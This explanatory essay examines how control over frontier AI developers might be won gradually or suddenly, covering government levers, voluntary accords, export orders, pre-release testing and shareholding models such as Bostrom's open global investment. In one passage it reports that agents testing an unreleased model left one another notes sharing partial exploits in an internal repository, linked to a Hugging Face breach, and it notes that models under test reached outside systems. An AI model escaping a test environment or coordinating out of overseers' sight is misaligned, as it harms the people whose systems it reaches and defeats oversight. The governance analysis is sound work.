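# Gradual or Sudden: How Control over Advanced AI Developers Might Be Won

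## What does it mean to control an AI developer, and what is a power vacuum?

A frontier developer is a company or state body that trains AI systems at or near the most capable level. Only a few exist, and most are private companies. Their systems write software, look for security holes in other people's software and do part of the research behind the next generation of systems, so a growing number of governments, investors, founders and staff want a say in what the developers do. Some expect to get it step by step, through testing, contracts, licences and ownership stakes. Others expect someone to seize control suddenly, or a leap in ability so large that whoever has the new system no longer needs anyone's permission. They disagree largely about whether the gradual route leaves a period when nobody is in charge.

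By late 2026 three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, led the field. Benaich (2026), in the annual investor's survey *The State of AI Report 2026*, described the frontier as a race between them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on their safety practices twice a year, covers nine: those three, plus Meta and xAI in the United States, Mistral in France, and Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China. Some developers publish their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best models with downloadable weights trail the best closed ones by about four months. That lag limits the conclusions that follow, because control over a developer does not extend to copies it has already released.

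### What there is to control

Control over a developer means the power to decide what it trains, who holds the model weights, what it releases and who may use its models, and to enforce those decisions. A regulator that has a legal right to stop a release but no way of learning that one is coming does not have control in this sense. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) divides control similarly, into custody, release authority, access and ultimate decision rights, and places formal seizure of a company at the far end of a long continuum.

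Someone can hold one of these powers without the others. Whoever directs training chooses what kind of system will exist. Custody of the weights is a separate power, since a thief with a copy has the model but no say over the company. Control over release is separate too. Anthropic, for example, withheld its model Mythos from the public and gave it only to selected technology companies and to organisations responsible for critical software.

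The loudest fight of early 2026 was over permitted uses, and it involved no attempt to buy the developer, Anthropic. The company had put its Claude models into classified government systems on the condition that nobody use them for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon reportedly pushed back. The Cairo Review reads the quarrel as a fight over who draws the line between use that is lawful and safe and use that is strategically necessary, rather than over whether AI should be useful to the state.

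Computing power and people also give leverage over all of these. Developers train and run their models largely on the machines of a few cloud companies, which can see much of what happens on them. In June 2026, according to press reports that the essay cites, Amazon's cloud arm warned US officials of a possible way around the safeguards on Fable 5, the public version of a Mythos model, and the government then restricted access to Fable 5. The essay suggests that cloud firms may become "quasi-regulators" of frontier AI. A developer's researchers have leverage because they can quit, and whoever takes over a laboratory without them gains less than it seems.

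Owning part of a developer is different from controlling it, as Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 shows. Amazon holds close to 11 percent of the company and Google's parent Alphabet nearly 10 percent, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). At the listing price their stakes were worth roughly $159 billion and $149 billion, but the shares carry no votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for the listing, describes a single share, belonging to a company of the seven co-founders, that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. A trust holds another special class of stock that lets it elect most of the board. Neither holding entitles its holder to any profit. If the reports about June are right, Amazon's influence on the fate of Fable 5 came from running the servers, not from its shares.

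Several groups might want control of an AI developer, and the most obvious is a single government. The Chinese state already steers its developers through procurement, the allocation of computing power and party channels, mostly without owning them, and the US government has been moving towards closer oversight of its own developers. Several governments might also act together, though no body for doing so exists. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, has suggested a mechanism that could include China, modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear sites. Shareholders and boards have formal powers over a company whatever governments do. Insiders, meaning founders, executives and employees, carry out everyone else's decisions and can therefore refuse to.

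### How control changes hands

Gradual influence is control that someone builds up in steps, each of which leaves the company's management and owners in place. A current case is the accord between the Trump administration and a group of AI companies. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, describes the accord as nonbinding. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the signatories agreed on 3 December 2026 to have an internal team and an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of the month, and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the January date. Each step is small, and none removes an executive. When a government gains many such forms of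 influence without taking full ownership, writers call the process soft nationalization.

A company may even begin to defer to a government long before any law or agreement requires it to. The essay *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most mental work) describes a hypothetical case in which a couple of officials visit each leading laboratory and ask unofficially to follow its progress. They hope the arrangement will not have to become official.

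An abrupt takeover is a single act that transfers control over decisions from its current holders to someone else, by law, by force or by a boardroom vote. OpenAI's board attempted one by vote on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board had the legal right to do this, but Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that staff revolted, investors applied pressure, and within four days Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were on their way out.

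A government can intervene abruptly in an AI developer without taking control of it. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Anthropic disabled access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 12 June 2026 after the US government ordered it to suspend access for anyone who was not a US national. The order took one decision away from Anthropic overnight but did not change who controlled the company, its weights or its research.

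Power can also shift without a formal decision, such as a new law or a sale of shares. A capability jump, or discontinuity, is a rise in what AI systems can do that is much larger than expected from the earlier trend. If one happens inside a developer, whoever holds the new system gains abilities that everybody else lacks. The holder may be the company's management, a small team inside it, or a government with early access.

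A mild version of such a shift came to light on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They also restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They say the public faces no immediate threat. Still, until the companies made those reports, a few of their people could choose whom to tell because of what their models could do. They had that choice whether the discovery came from a true jump or merely from fast, steady progress, which outsiders cannot determine because the dates are secret.

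### What a power vacuum is

A power vacuum is a period in which nobody has both the recognised authority and the practical ability to direct a developer or its systems. Staff may still come to work and customers may still receive models, so the vacuum becomes apparent only when somebody needs a binding decision and cannot get one. It can also cover a single question, such as whether a particular model may be sold, while everything else at the company runs normally. A power vacuum can arise in three ways.

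An old authority may fade before a new one is ready. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), reporting on the summer edition of the safety index, concluded that the voluntary system the companies had built was eroding before governments had put a durable alternative in place. The Future of Life Institute designed the index to put pressure on companies, so its assessments may lean harsh. The nonbinding accord of late 2026 fills some of the gap, but how much depends on what happens when a signatory misses a deadline.

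A decision may also arise over which no one has settled authority. The clearest example is the Fable 5 affair. The Cairo Review says it "remains unclear" who may decide whether a frontier model is released, delayed or changed, and describes cloud providers, laboratories, intelligence agencies and White House officials improvising a procedure. The same uncertainty exists inside companies. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate in Anthropic's arrangements requiring management to defer to the board on releasing a dangerous model. Federal policy has not settled the matter either. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, pointed out in October that the administration had still not published its framework for frontier models, so the public did not know which models it covers. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created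 a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes that framework as voluntary in name only. If so, officials have considerable practical power over releases but less recognised authority, the reverse of the OpenAI board's position in 2023.

A power vacuum can also arise when a legal authority still exists but no longer fits what it is meant to govern. Export rules, for example, restrict the "release" of controlled "technology", which suits a blueprint better than a model that composes new answers on request. One could argue that each answer is itself technology, but an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog raises several problems with this. The June export order named the models and no particular outputs, outputs that nobody has requested do not yet exist, and the office that administers the rules had taken the view that potential access is not release. An authority can also apply too late.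 The executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government access to a model for 30 days before release. The cryptographic discoveries came from unreleased models under test, and an official who first sees a model a month before release will learn of such discoveries only if the developer volunteers them, as both companies did.

Some writers think this worry is exaggerated. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* argues that existing American laws on exports, secrecy and defence production are already so broad that a company would be foolish to answer an official request with "see you in court". The writer claims no expertise in law, and the June order has since shown that a company may comply at once even while lawyers doubt the order's legal basis. The essay does allow that a developer might escape its own government's control if takeoff, the passage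 from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it, were quite fast.

### A jump, or just fast growth?

Fast growth is easy to confuse with a jump, but arithmetic can distinguish them. One common measure of AI capability is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Using data from the evaluation group METR, Mozilla put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, at about 12 hours and found that the horizon of closed models doubled every 5.5 months. On that trend, the horizon after *t* months is 12 × 2^(*t*/5.5) hours, or about 13.6 hours after one month and 54 hours after twelve.

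A rise from 12 hours to 54 over a year is ordinary progress if the trend predicted it and each month added about 13 percent, though an official who looks once a year may well call it a jump. If the 54-hour model had instead appeared after a single month, when the trend predicted 13.6 hours, it would have been a capability jump. It would have beaten the prediction by a factor of four, which is two doublings, or eleven months of ordinary progress arriving at once. The definition has no sharp threshold for "much larger", but counting the months of progress that arrive early gives people something definite to disagree about.

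Progress in AI can surprise people even when it is smooth. Benaich observes that models now approach the maximum score within months on tests meant to challenge them for years, which is how steep, smooth growth looks to the people who wrote the tests. Secrecy adds to the surprise, since developers use their own models inside the company before the public sees them, a practice called internal deployment, and outsiders then see steady progress as a sudden jump. A small gain in ability can also greatly change who can do what, because a model slightly better than its predecessor may be the first that can find a flaw in a cipher. Whether capabilities have in fact been rising smoothly is a contested empirical question.

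### Four combinations

Control can come gradually or abruptly, and so can gains in capability. That makes four situations.

| | Gradual capability gains | Sudden capability gains |
|---|---|---|
| **Gradual control** | A government adds tests, contracts and reporting rules one at a time while each new model improves somewhat on the last. | The rules are half built when one developer finds itself with a model far stronger than anyone had planned for. |
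| **Abrupt control** | A government or a board takes over a developer in a single act, although no startling new model has appeared. | A model far beyond the trend appears, and a government seizes the developer within days or weeks. |

The rows and columns are related. The Cairo Review essay predicts that the United States will proceed by stages unless a "truly discontinuous capability shock" changes the political calculation. On this view, sudden gains tend to move governments from the upper row to the lower one. The essay also lists a training run or a jump in ability that regulators learn of too late as a likely trigger of harder measures. A government that first sees new models on the day of release will therefore be in the right-hand column even if progress inside the laboratories has been smooth.

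## How much control can a government gain step by step?

People who expect the US government to gain influence over AI developers gradually, through soft nationalization, argue that it has little interest in owning them. Officials want to keep the technology from rival states, use it for the country's own cyber defence and weapons programmes, and stop anyone from building something catastrophic with it. A government can pursue each aim through a specific power over a developer, such as a veto over foreign customers, and leave the rest of the business alone.

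On this view, government ownership would add little and be hard to achieve. Proponents argued in 2024 that the AI industry, with more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of participants, was nothing like the nuclear research that Washington ran during the Second World War. Google and Meta had integrated their AI laboratories into the rest of their business, so seizing a laboratory would damage the whole company. American officials also tend to credit private competition for the country's lead. Proponents therefore expect officials to combine a few levers at a time and resort to full ownership only if these fail.

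Two hypothetical scenarios show different degrees of government control. In one, foreign governments hire away hundreds of top researchers with salaries in the tens of millions of dollars. The US government responds by posting liaison officers in laboratories to identify key researchers, limiting where those researchers may work and travel, and paying for joint research, but it leaves the companies in private hands. In the other, a biotech start-up discovers that its AI tool for developing vaccines can also design targeted viruses that more than a hundred laboratories could make. Officials conclude that no private company can safely hold such a tool, so the government buys the start-up, moves its staff into a federal agency and bans private research on the technique.

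Sceptics answer that legal trouble and market value are obstacles only while officials regard AI as an ordinary technology, and that a government would find a way round them if it believed superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) was close. Proponents accept that this could happen, but their forecast assumes there will be two to five years in which political involvement grows and officials try many of the levers.

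The Cairo Review groups the means of government control into three stages. The first, visibility, consists of mandatory reports, model evaluations, disclosure of large computing clusters and security requirements. In the second, conditional permission, the government gains a say over some releases, over who may use risky capabilities and over whether weights may leave the company. The third, operational integration, involves classified development work, defence agencies that depend on the models, and government direction of some computing capacity. Nationalization becomes a serious option only if the government finds these measures inadequate, or after a crisis.

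The stages have not happened in order. Anthropic's models were running in classified systems (the third stage) before any US office had settled authority over releases (the second). In June, the press reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, and Anthropic had placed engineers inside the agency to help. A government can therefore come to depend heavily on one model while having little say over the next.

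A government can gain some influence without any formal step. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* argues that unofficial visits to the laboratories can grow into firmer steering as powerful AI looks nearer. A company could pretend to comply while hiding its progress, but the essay expects this to fail against a determined government. By June 2026 several AI executives reportedly believed that officials expected early access to new models and constant consultation around launches, though no statute required either. But officials who rely on goodwill see only what the company chooses to show them, and the understanding may end when the people who reached it leave.

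### The levers, from weakest to strongest

The weakest form of control is a voluntary pledge. A company that breaks one risks embarrassment or a stronger measure later. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an independent external auditor should also assess the monitoring. An independent board committee should receive the reports and see that problems get fixed.

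The accord covers almost everything a developer does, since its first layer applies to training as well as release, but the companies keep every decision. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord has no penalties or enforcement mechanism. The accord also leaves open who chooses the auditors and what standards they apply, so a company that wanted to resist could hire an undemanding auditor and remain in good standing. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that he predicted the companies would be "policing each other". The signatories agreed to meet regularly about standards, but not to inspect one another.

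The AI Central blog post *Incumbent Advantage* objects that every signatory already had such controls and that the accord asks for less than the companies had publicly demanded that month. Its writer thinks the big laboratories promote safety rules to burden smaller rivals, and so has a reason to play down the accord. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had been calling for a slowdown, said at the signing that how to address the risks was "still under discussion" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

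Pledges can become firmer over time, however. The accord states that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", and nine weeks after signing it the companies agreed to their first deadlines. By 31 December they are to hire an auditor and announce how they will keep models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to Reuters. The commitment on computer systems came after months in which Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed that models under test had reached systems outside the test environment.

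A reporting duty goes further, because the company must tell the government certain things. It does not control the company's conduct, but it gives officials information they need to act. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for mobilising industry, to make developers of powerful models share safety-test results and information about large computing clusters. The Commerce Department then started work on reporting rules. AGORA, a database of AI policy, now lists Biden's order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. A company can resist a reporting duty by interpreting it narrowly or by suing, and a newly elected president can end the duty, as happened here.

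Investigators can also compel information, but they do so after something has gone wrong. On 30 September, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, revealed that it was investigating how OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies contained their AI agents and what they disclosed about incidents. AI Central reports that the agency plans to compel information and testimony from executives.

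Pre-release testing lets officials examine the model itself. In the United States, it is based on the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Agencies had 60 days to build a classified process for measuring a model's ability in cyber operations, and the director of the NSA decides which models meet the threshold for "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary arrangement under which developers can ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, and help choose those partners.

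The figure of 30 days emerged from a dispute. A draft that the administration rejected in May allowed up to 90 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and some industry officials had pushed for 14. The order explicitly states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing one. This bar applies only to that section, and the order leaves intact whatever powers agencies already have by law. Ten days after Trump signed it, the administration used export rules to restrict Fable 5. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's client note, calls the order "voluntary in form" but stresses how much lasting machinery it creates.

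Officials settled the details with a few large companies in August and kept them private. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) gives an outline based on accounts from people familiar with the process. The framework reportedly covers state-of-the-art closed models that pose a national security risk, but one person said that officials had not clearly defined "state of the art" or "national security risk". Officials asked for models as close to launch as possible.

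Testing of this kind gives the government some influence over when a model is released and who uses it first. A company can stay out of the scheme without penalty under the order, but the Skadden lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, warn that it may then be at a disadvantage in competing for government contracts and trusted-partner status. A company can also avoid testing by publishing its model's weights, since the framework appears to exclude open-weight models. The order's benchmark measures only cyber ability, so a model with alarming skill in biology but ordinary skill in hacking might never reach the threshold, unless officials read "national security risk" more broadly than the order does.

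Through procurement contracts, a government buys access and attaches conditions to the purchase. These contracts can influence how a developer's models are used, especially by the government itself. A developer can resist by refusing the terms, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. The government and the developer can also come to depend on each other. The Cairo Review expects that once frontier models become central to cyber operations, targeting or logistics, the state will demand assured access and the right to override the company. A government that can't easily switch suppliers has a weak position in ordinary negotiations and a strong motive to use compulsion.

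Security clearances give the government some influence over a developer's staff, because it vets people before they may see classified material and can withdraw permission later. Since the cyber benchmarks are classified, staff may need clearances to learn how officials judged their model, and Levi and colleagues advise companies to obtain them. Clearances also affect who can test models. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat who wants compulsory reviews, argues that outside testing organisations cannot replace the government partly because they lack clearances, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports. A developer can limit this influence by keeping classified work in a small separate team, and it has good reason to, since many of its best researchers are foreigners who could not easily get a clearance.

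A company needs an export licence before it sends controlled technology abroad or shares it with a foreigner. A government can use this requirement to cut off users and to control who holds a model's weights. Of the levers discussed so far, it is the first that can stop something a company has already decided to do. It affects AI developers strongly because their customers and staff come from many countries. If a company cannot immediately separate Americans from foreigners, an order about foreigners forces it to close the model to everybody, as happened in June. The company can dispute whether a model's answers count as exports, but it will probably have to comply first.

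The government's strongest tool short of a takeover is a priority order under the Defense Production Act, which can require a company to accept a defence order and fill it ahead of its other customers. For an AI developer, that could mean handing over scarce computing capacity or serving an agency it would rather refuse. A company could object that it does not sell a model without safeguards, and that the act lets the government be served first but not change the product. The Cairo Review lists priority measures among the tools officials would look for if a leading laboratory refused certain uses or its employees revolted against defence work. So far, the act's clearest use on AI developers in general has been Biden's reporting duty, one of the mildest uses of the act.

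### Washington in December 2026

On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and it answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its vice chairs run the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research arm and the government's personnel office. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the group has 120 days to report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027, the day after the accord's last deadline.

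Under its reported charter, the Force's members are to reopen the question of whether laboratories should be legally required to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. Clayton has said he expects governance to develop through dialogue and has pointed to the way the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve manage risk. Both bodies have statutory powers, whereas a later president could revoke any powers the Force has. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, similarly complained that the initiative lacks a durable strategy with authority from Congress.

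The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it organises criminal and civil enforcement and acts as the department's contact with the Force. The task force's stated targets are mainly foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters who misuse AI, so it adds little direct control over developers. But it gives officials a central place to decide which existing laws to enforce against whom, which makes developers more likely to comply with informal requests.

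Binding rules would have to come from Congress, and several proposals would turn today's voluntary arrangements into law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills with the same basic design. Under each, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would evaluate advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. One of the three, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before any release, which Hashim and colleagues regard as in effect a formal version of what the administration already does.

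A fourth bill, the American AI Security Act from Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler, would make the NSA's review compulsory. Developers would hand over covered models, along with information about their training and safety tests, for 30 days, which the government could extend by another 30. They would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment, but if the agency missed its deadline, they could deploy anyway. This protects developers from an indefinite hold, but it also means that an agency without enough staff to finish a review on time could not block deployment.

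Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They would need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, and two thirds of both chambers to override a veto from a president who has resisted binding rules. Some Republicans have sponsored frontier AI bills, so a compromise is possible. But the scope and timing of any law are uncertain under divided government, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The government may therefore have roughly the same powers over AI developers in December 2027 as it has in December 2026, even though the models will have advanced.

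### How China steers its developers

The Chinese government has more coercive power over its companies than Washington has over American ones, so it has less need to seize them. The Cairo Review calls its method "state steering." The Review's account relies largely on public policy documents, and private instructions to companies seldom become public, so it is better evidence of which tools officials have than of how often they use them.

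Beijing can influence the release and use of AI models through filing rules, which require developers to register their models with the authorities. The authorities can also use data rules and cybersecurity reviews. The state influences training through access to computing. It builds large computing platforms, buys and leases capacity, and pushes its own enterprises to invest in more, so a company that wants cheap computing has a reason to train what officials favour. Officials can influence any company decision through Party channels and administrative guidance, because they can convey what Beijing wants without issuing an order that the company could contest. The state also rewards companies that cooperate with procurement contracts.

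The essay argues that seizing these firms would harm what Beijing wants from them. They depend on young engineers who can leave, fast product cycles, commercial customers, and contact with researchers and software developers abroad. A nationalized laboratory that lost its best people and spent its time satisfying bureaucrats could fall behind even with privileged access to state computers. Official policy reflects this worry by stressing better pay, easier movement between companies and research institutes, and support for private firms. A 2025 law also reaffirmed the place of private business in the economy. But the government could still smother the companies gradually, through many instructions that each seem modest.

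Beijing might act more harshly if a company became indispensable and still resisted guidance, if war threatened over Taiwan, or if an American laboratory crossed a dangerous threshold while China relied on firms with different priorities. Even then, according to the essay, tighter licensing, compulsory government access and closer control of computing would probably come before any formal change of ownership. Developers can escape Beijing's control over training by using offshore clusters or foreign cloud services, which the essay lists as another likely trigger for harsher measures. Beijing also cannot regain control over how people abroad use Chinese models whose weights have been openly published.

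### Which decisions the levers reach

Federal influence in the United States is uneven across the four decisions that make up control over a developer.

| Decision | What reaches it in December 2026 | What the developer still decides |
|---|---|---|
| What to train | Monitoring that the company runs itself under the accord | Whether to start a training run, how large and for what purpose |
| Who holds the weights | Export rules on transfers to foreigners; reported secure storage during a government review | How to guard the weights the rest of the time, and whether to publish them |
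| What to release | Up to 30 days of voluntary early access; official pressure; export orders | The final decision, unless an order intervenes |
| Who may use it | Contracts for the government's own use; export limits on foreigners | Terms for ordinary customers at home |

The levers are strongest at the bottom of the table and weakest at the top, and the case for gradual influence is sound for the lower half. Without buying a share, the US government has obtained early looks at new models, a say in who gets them first and, once, the withdrawal of a model from sale. Defenders of the gradual route can also point out that this took about six months. But most of these gains depend on the companies' cooperation, and the one measure that did not, the export order, was a sudden command rather than the next step in a gradual process.

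The upper half is a more serious problem for the argument. No lever now in use lets American officials stop or reshape a training run, and the capabilities that worry them can cause trouble before release. Two OpenAI security researchers traced a breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to early May 2026. Autonomous agents in a test of an unreleased model struggled with their assigned security tasks and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The repository became a kind of message board where they shared partial exploits. OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A review that starts 30 days before release would have come too late to prevent it.

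Under the August framework, while the government holds a model for review, it would keep the model in a high-security environment, log access to it and limit its use by the company's own employees, according to Nolan. If officials enforce this, the government will for the first time have some control over how a developer uses its own unreleased system. But the restriction begins only when the company submits the model, and officials have asked for models that are almost ready to launch, so staff could already have been using the model for months. The American AI Security Act would not close this gap, because its review would also start before release rather than before training.

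Evaluators inside the companies could narrow it sooner. *AI #197*, by thezvi, notes that OpenAI has announced it will allow some form of embedded evaluators. Amodei has published a five-part proposal for legislation, along with steps that Anthropic is taking on its own. An embedded evaluator can see a training run as it happens. Whether that amounts to influence depends on whom the evaluator reports to, and a company that admits outsiders voluntarily can also ask them to leave. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that oversight gets harder as models grow more powerful, because it gets harder to understand why they act as they do (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026).

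Tighter control over American developers also has a drawback that grows with each step. Whenever officials delay or restrict an American model through a process that outsiders cannot follow, foreign governments and businesses have one more reason to choose a Chinese model with downloadable weights, which Washington cannot switch off. The Cairo Review expects the Fable 5 affair to speed up this shift. The August framework leaves out models with downloadable weights, so officials get an early look at models from the companies most willing to cooperate but not at the foreign releases that worry them most.

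## Can shares and board seats give gradual control?

A government whose rules cover a model's release but not its training could try to influence training from inside the company. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the board, the board appoints the chief executive, and the chief executive decides what to train. Someone who gradually bought shares or gained board seats could therefore, in principle, influence the decisions that testing and export rules miss. This depends on which shares carry votes, and AI developers have separated voting rights from financial stakes more thoroughly than most companies.

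### Bostrom's open global investment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks wide share ownership should be part of how the world governs AGI. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, describes a model with five elements:

- Companies develop AGI, and investors all over the world can buy their shares. Foreign governments can too, perhaps up to a cap such as 20% for any one country.
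- Pledges, laws, treaties and data centres in several countries make it hard for any government to expropriate the company, that is, to seize it from its owners.
- The company governs itself more strictly than a normal large corporation, for instance through a board that meets more often and has its own resources for oversight.
- The host government sets rules for responsible development and can block unsafe products or halt work on more advanced models. It may also enter a partnership with the company.
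- Countries add international agreements as far as they want them and can get them.

Bostrom thinks the present arrangement roughly matches this model, so the proposal is partly an argument against replacing it with nationalization. The model is meant for the years before full superintelligence, and Bostrom is not strongly convinced of it. Since the paper appeared, the world has moved closer to the model's first element. Anthropic raised about $81.3 billion in its November 2026 listing, and Singapore's state investment fund GIC said it would keep its stake, worth roughly $15 billion at the offer price, according to UA.News' *Сінгапурський фонд GIC має намір зберегти інвестиції в ШІ-компанію Anthropic*.

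The main alternative to the open investment model is a government project like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Bostrom's case against a state project is strongest if AGI may be only a few years away, because the companies, investors and property law needed for open investment already exist. A state project needs huge public funding and the cooperation of firms that would lose by it. One estimate, in a summary of the debate on the discussion site LessWrong, is that open investment would take months to set up and a state project years. Bostrom also argues that a dangerous step under open investment needs the consent of both the company and the host government, while in a state project only the government has to agree.

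Foreign reactions also matter when there is little time to calm them. An American state project would exclude the 95.8% of humanity who live elsewhere, giving their governments strong reasons to race against it or sabotage it. Foreign investors in an AI company would at least share in its profits. Bostrom thinks they would also have firmer legal protection than a treaty gives them, because Congress can override a treaty with a later statute, while the US Constitution requires compensation for seized property, including property that foreigners own. In 1946, Congress cut Britain off from nuclear technology that Britain and the US had developed together, despite a wartime agreement to keep cooperating.

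Bostrom compares inequality of ownership using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). It is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide and about 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else. This comparison works better for profits than for influence. Anthropic has shareholders on several continents, but seven people direct 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters. Bostrom would like votes to be widely spread too, though his paper's illustration includes founder shares with 1,000 votes each.

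Wei Dai, who turned down an early invitation to invest in Anthropic, objects that the model rewards founders and early investors for making the world more dangerous. Bostrom replies that people invested under the existing rules, and that there should be a presumption against confiscating their gains afterwards. Governments could still tax the very largest gains more heavily, as long as the rates stay well below 100%. Bostrom's reply is fair to people who have already invested, but it does less to address the incentives of future founders, which a tax announced in advance could change.

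Another commenter asked what would stop a company from using its AGI to take over the world. Bostrom points to the two vetoes and adds that a government laboratory could attempt the same thing. But the government's veto depends on what it knows and what powers it has. The US government currently has no means of intervening in a training run, so only the company has a veto at that stage.

A third objection is that the model assumes secure property rights, which investors in China, for example, do not have. Bostrom answers that this makes the model less likely to come about there but no less desirable. This is a significant concession, since the assurance to foreigners is one of the model's main attractions. Shares also do not protect everything that foreigners care about. When the US government cut foreign users off from Fable 5 in June 2026, a foreign investor in Anthropic would have kept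 their shares but lost access to Fable 5.

In its full form, the model would also have the United States promise not to nationalize the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom suggests that a group of countries could also hold cryptographic keys, with the data centres shutting down unless enough of those countries kept sending signed messages. These measures would reassure investors, but they would leave the government with fewer options if its rules proved too slow.

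### Stakes bought, offered and proposed

The US government is already a large shareholder in the chipmaker Intel, having paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of the company under a 2025 agreement. It has no seat on the board, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*, and it promised to vote with the board on most matters. The stake therefore gives officials almost no formal say over what Intel makes or whom it sells to. It may give them informal influence, because few chief executives want to annoy their largest shareholders, but officials had informal influence over Intel before the government bought the stake.

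In June 2026 President Trump named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as companies in which the government might take stakes, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had first proposed the idea in 2025, a source told CNBC, according to Engadget's *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake*. Ziady (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* that by July OpenAI and the administration were discussing a 5% stake, worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation. Other American AI companies would give similar stakes to a fund modelled on Alaska's, which invests the state's oil wealth and pays out dividends.

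That design is about sharing profits. None of the reported terms would let the government decide what OpenAI trains or releases, and with 5% of the votes the government would lose any contested ballot unless other shareholders joined it. The deal may also need an act of Congress. A source told Reuters in July that Anthropic had held no such talks and was instead exploring a "digital dividend", which would pay Americans out of taxes on the AI sector (Rai, *OpenAI discusses giving US govt 5% stake*). When TIME asked Trump in the autumn about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he said "I might", which suggests that the idea was still being considered but that nothing had been settled.

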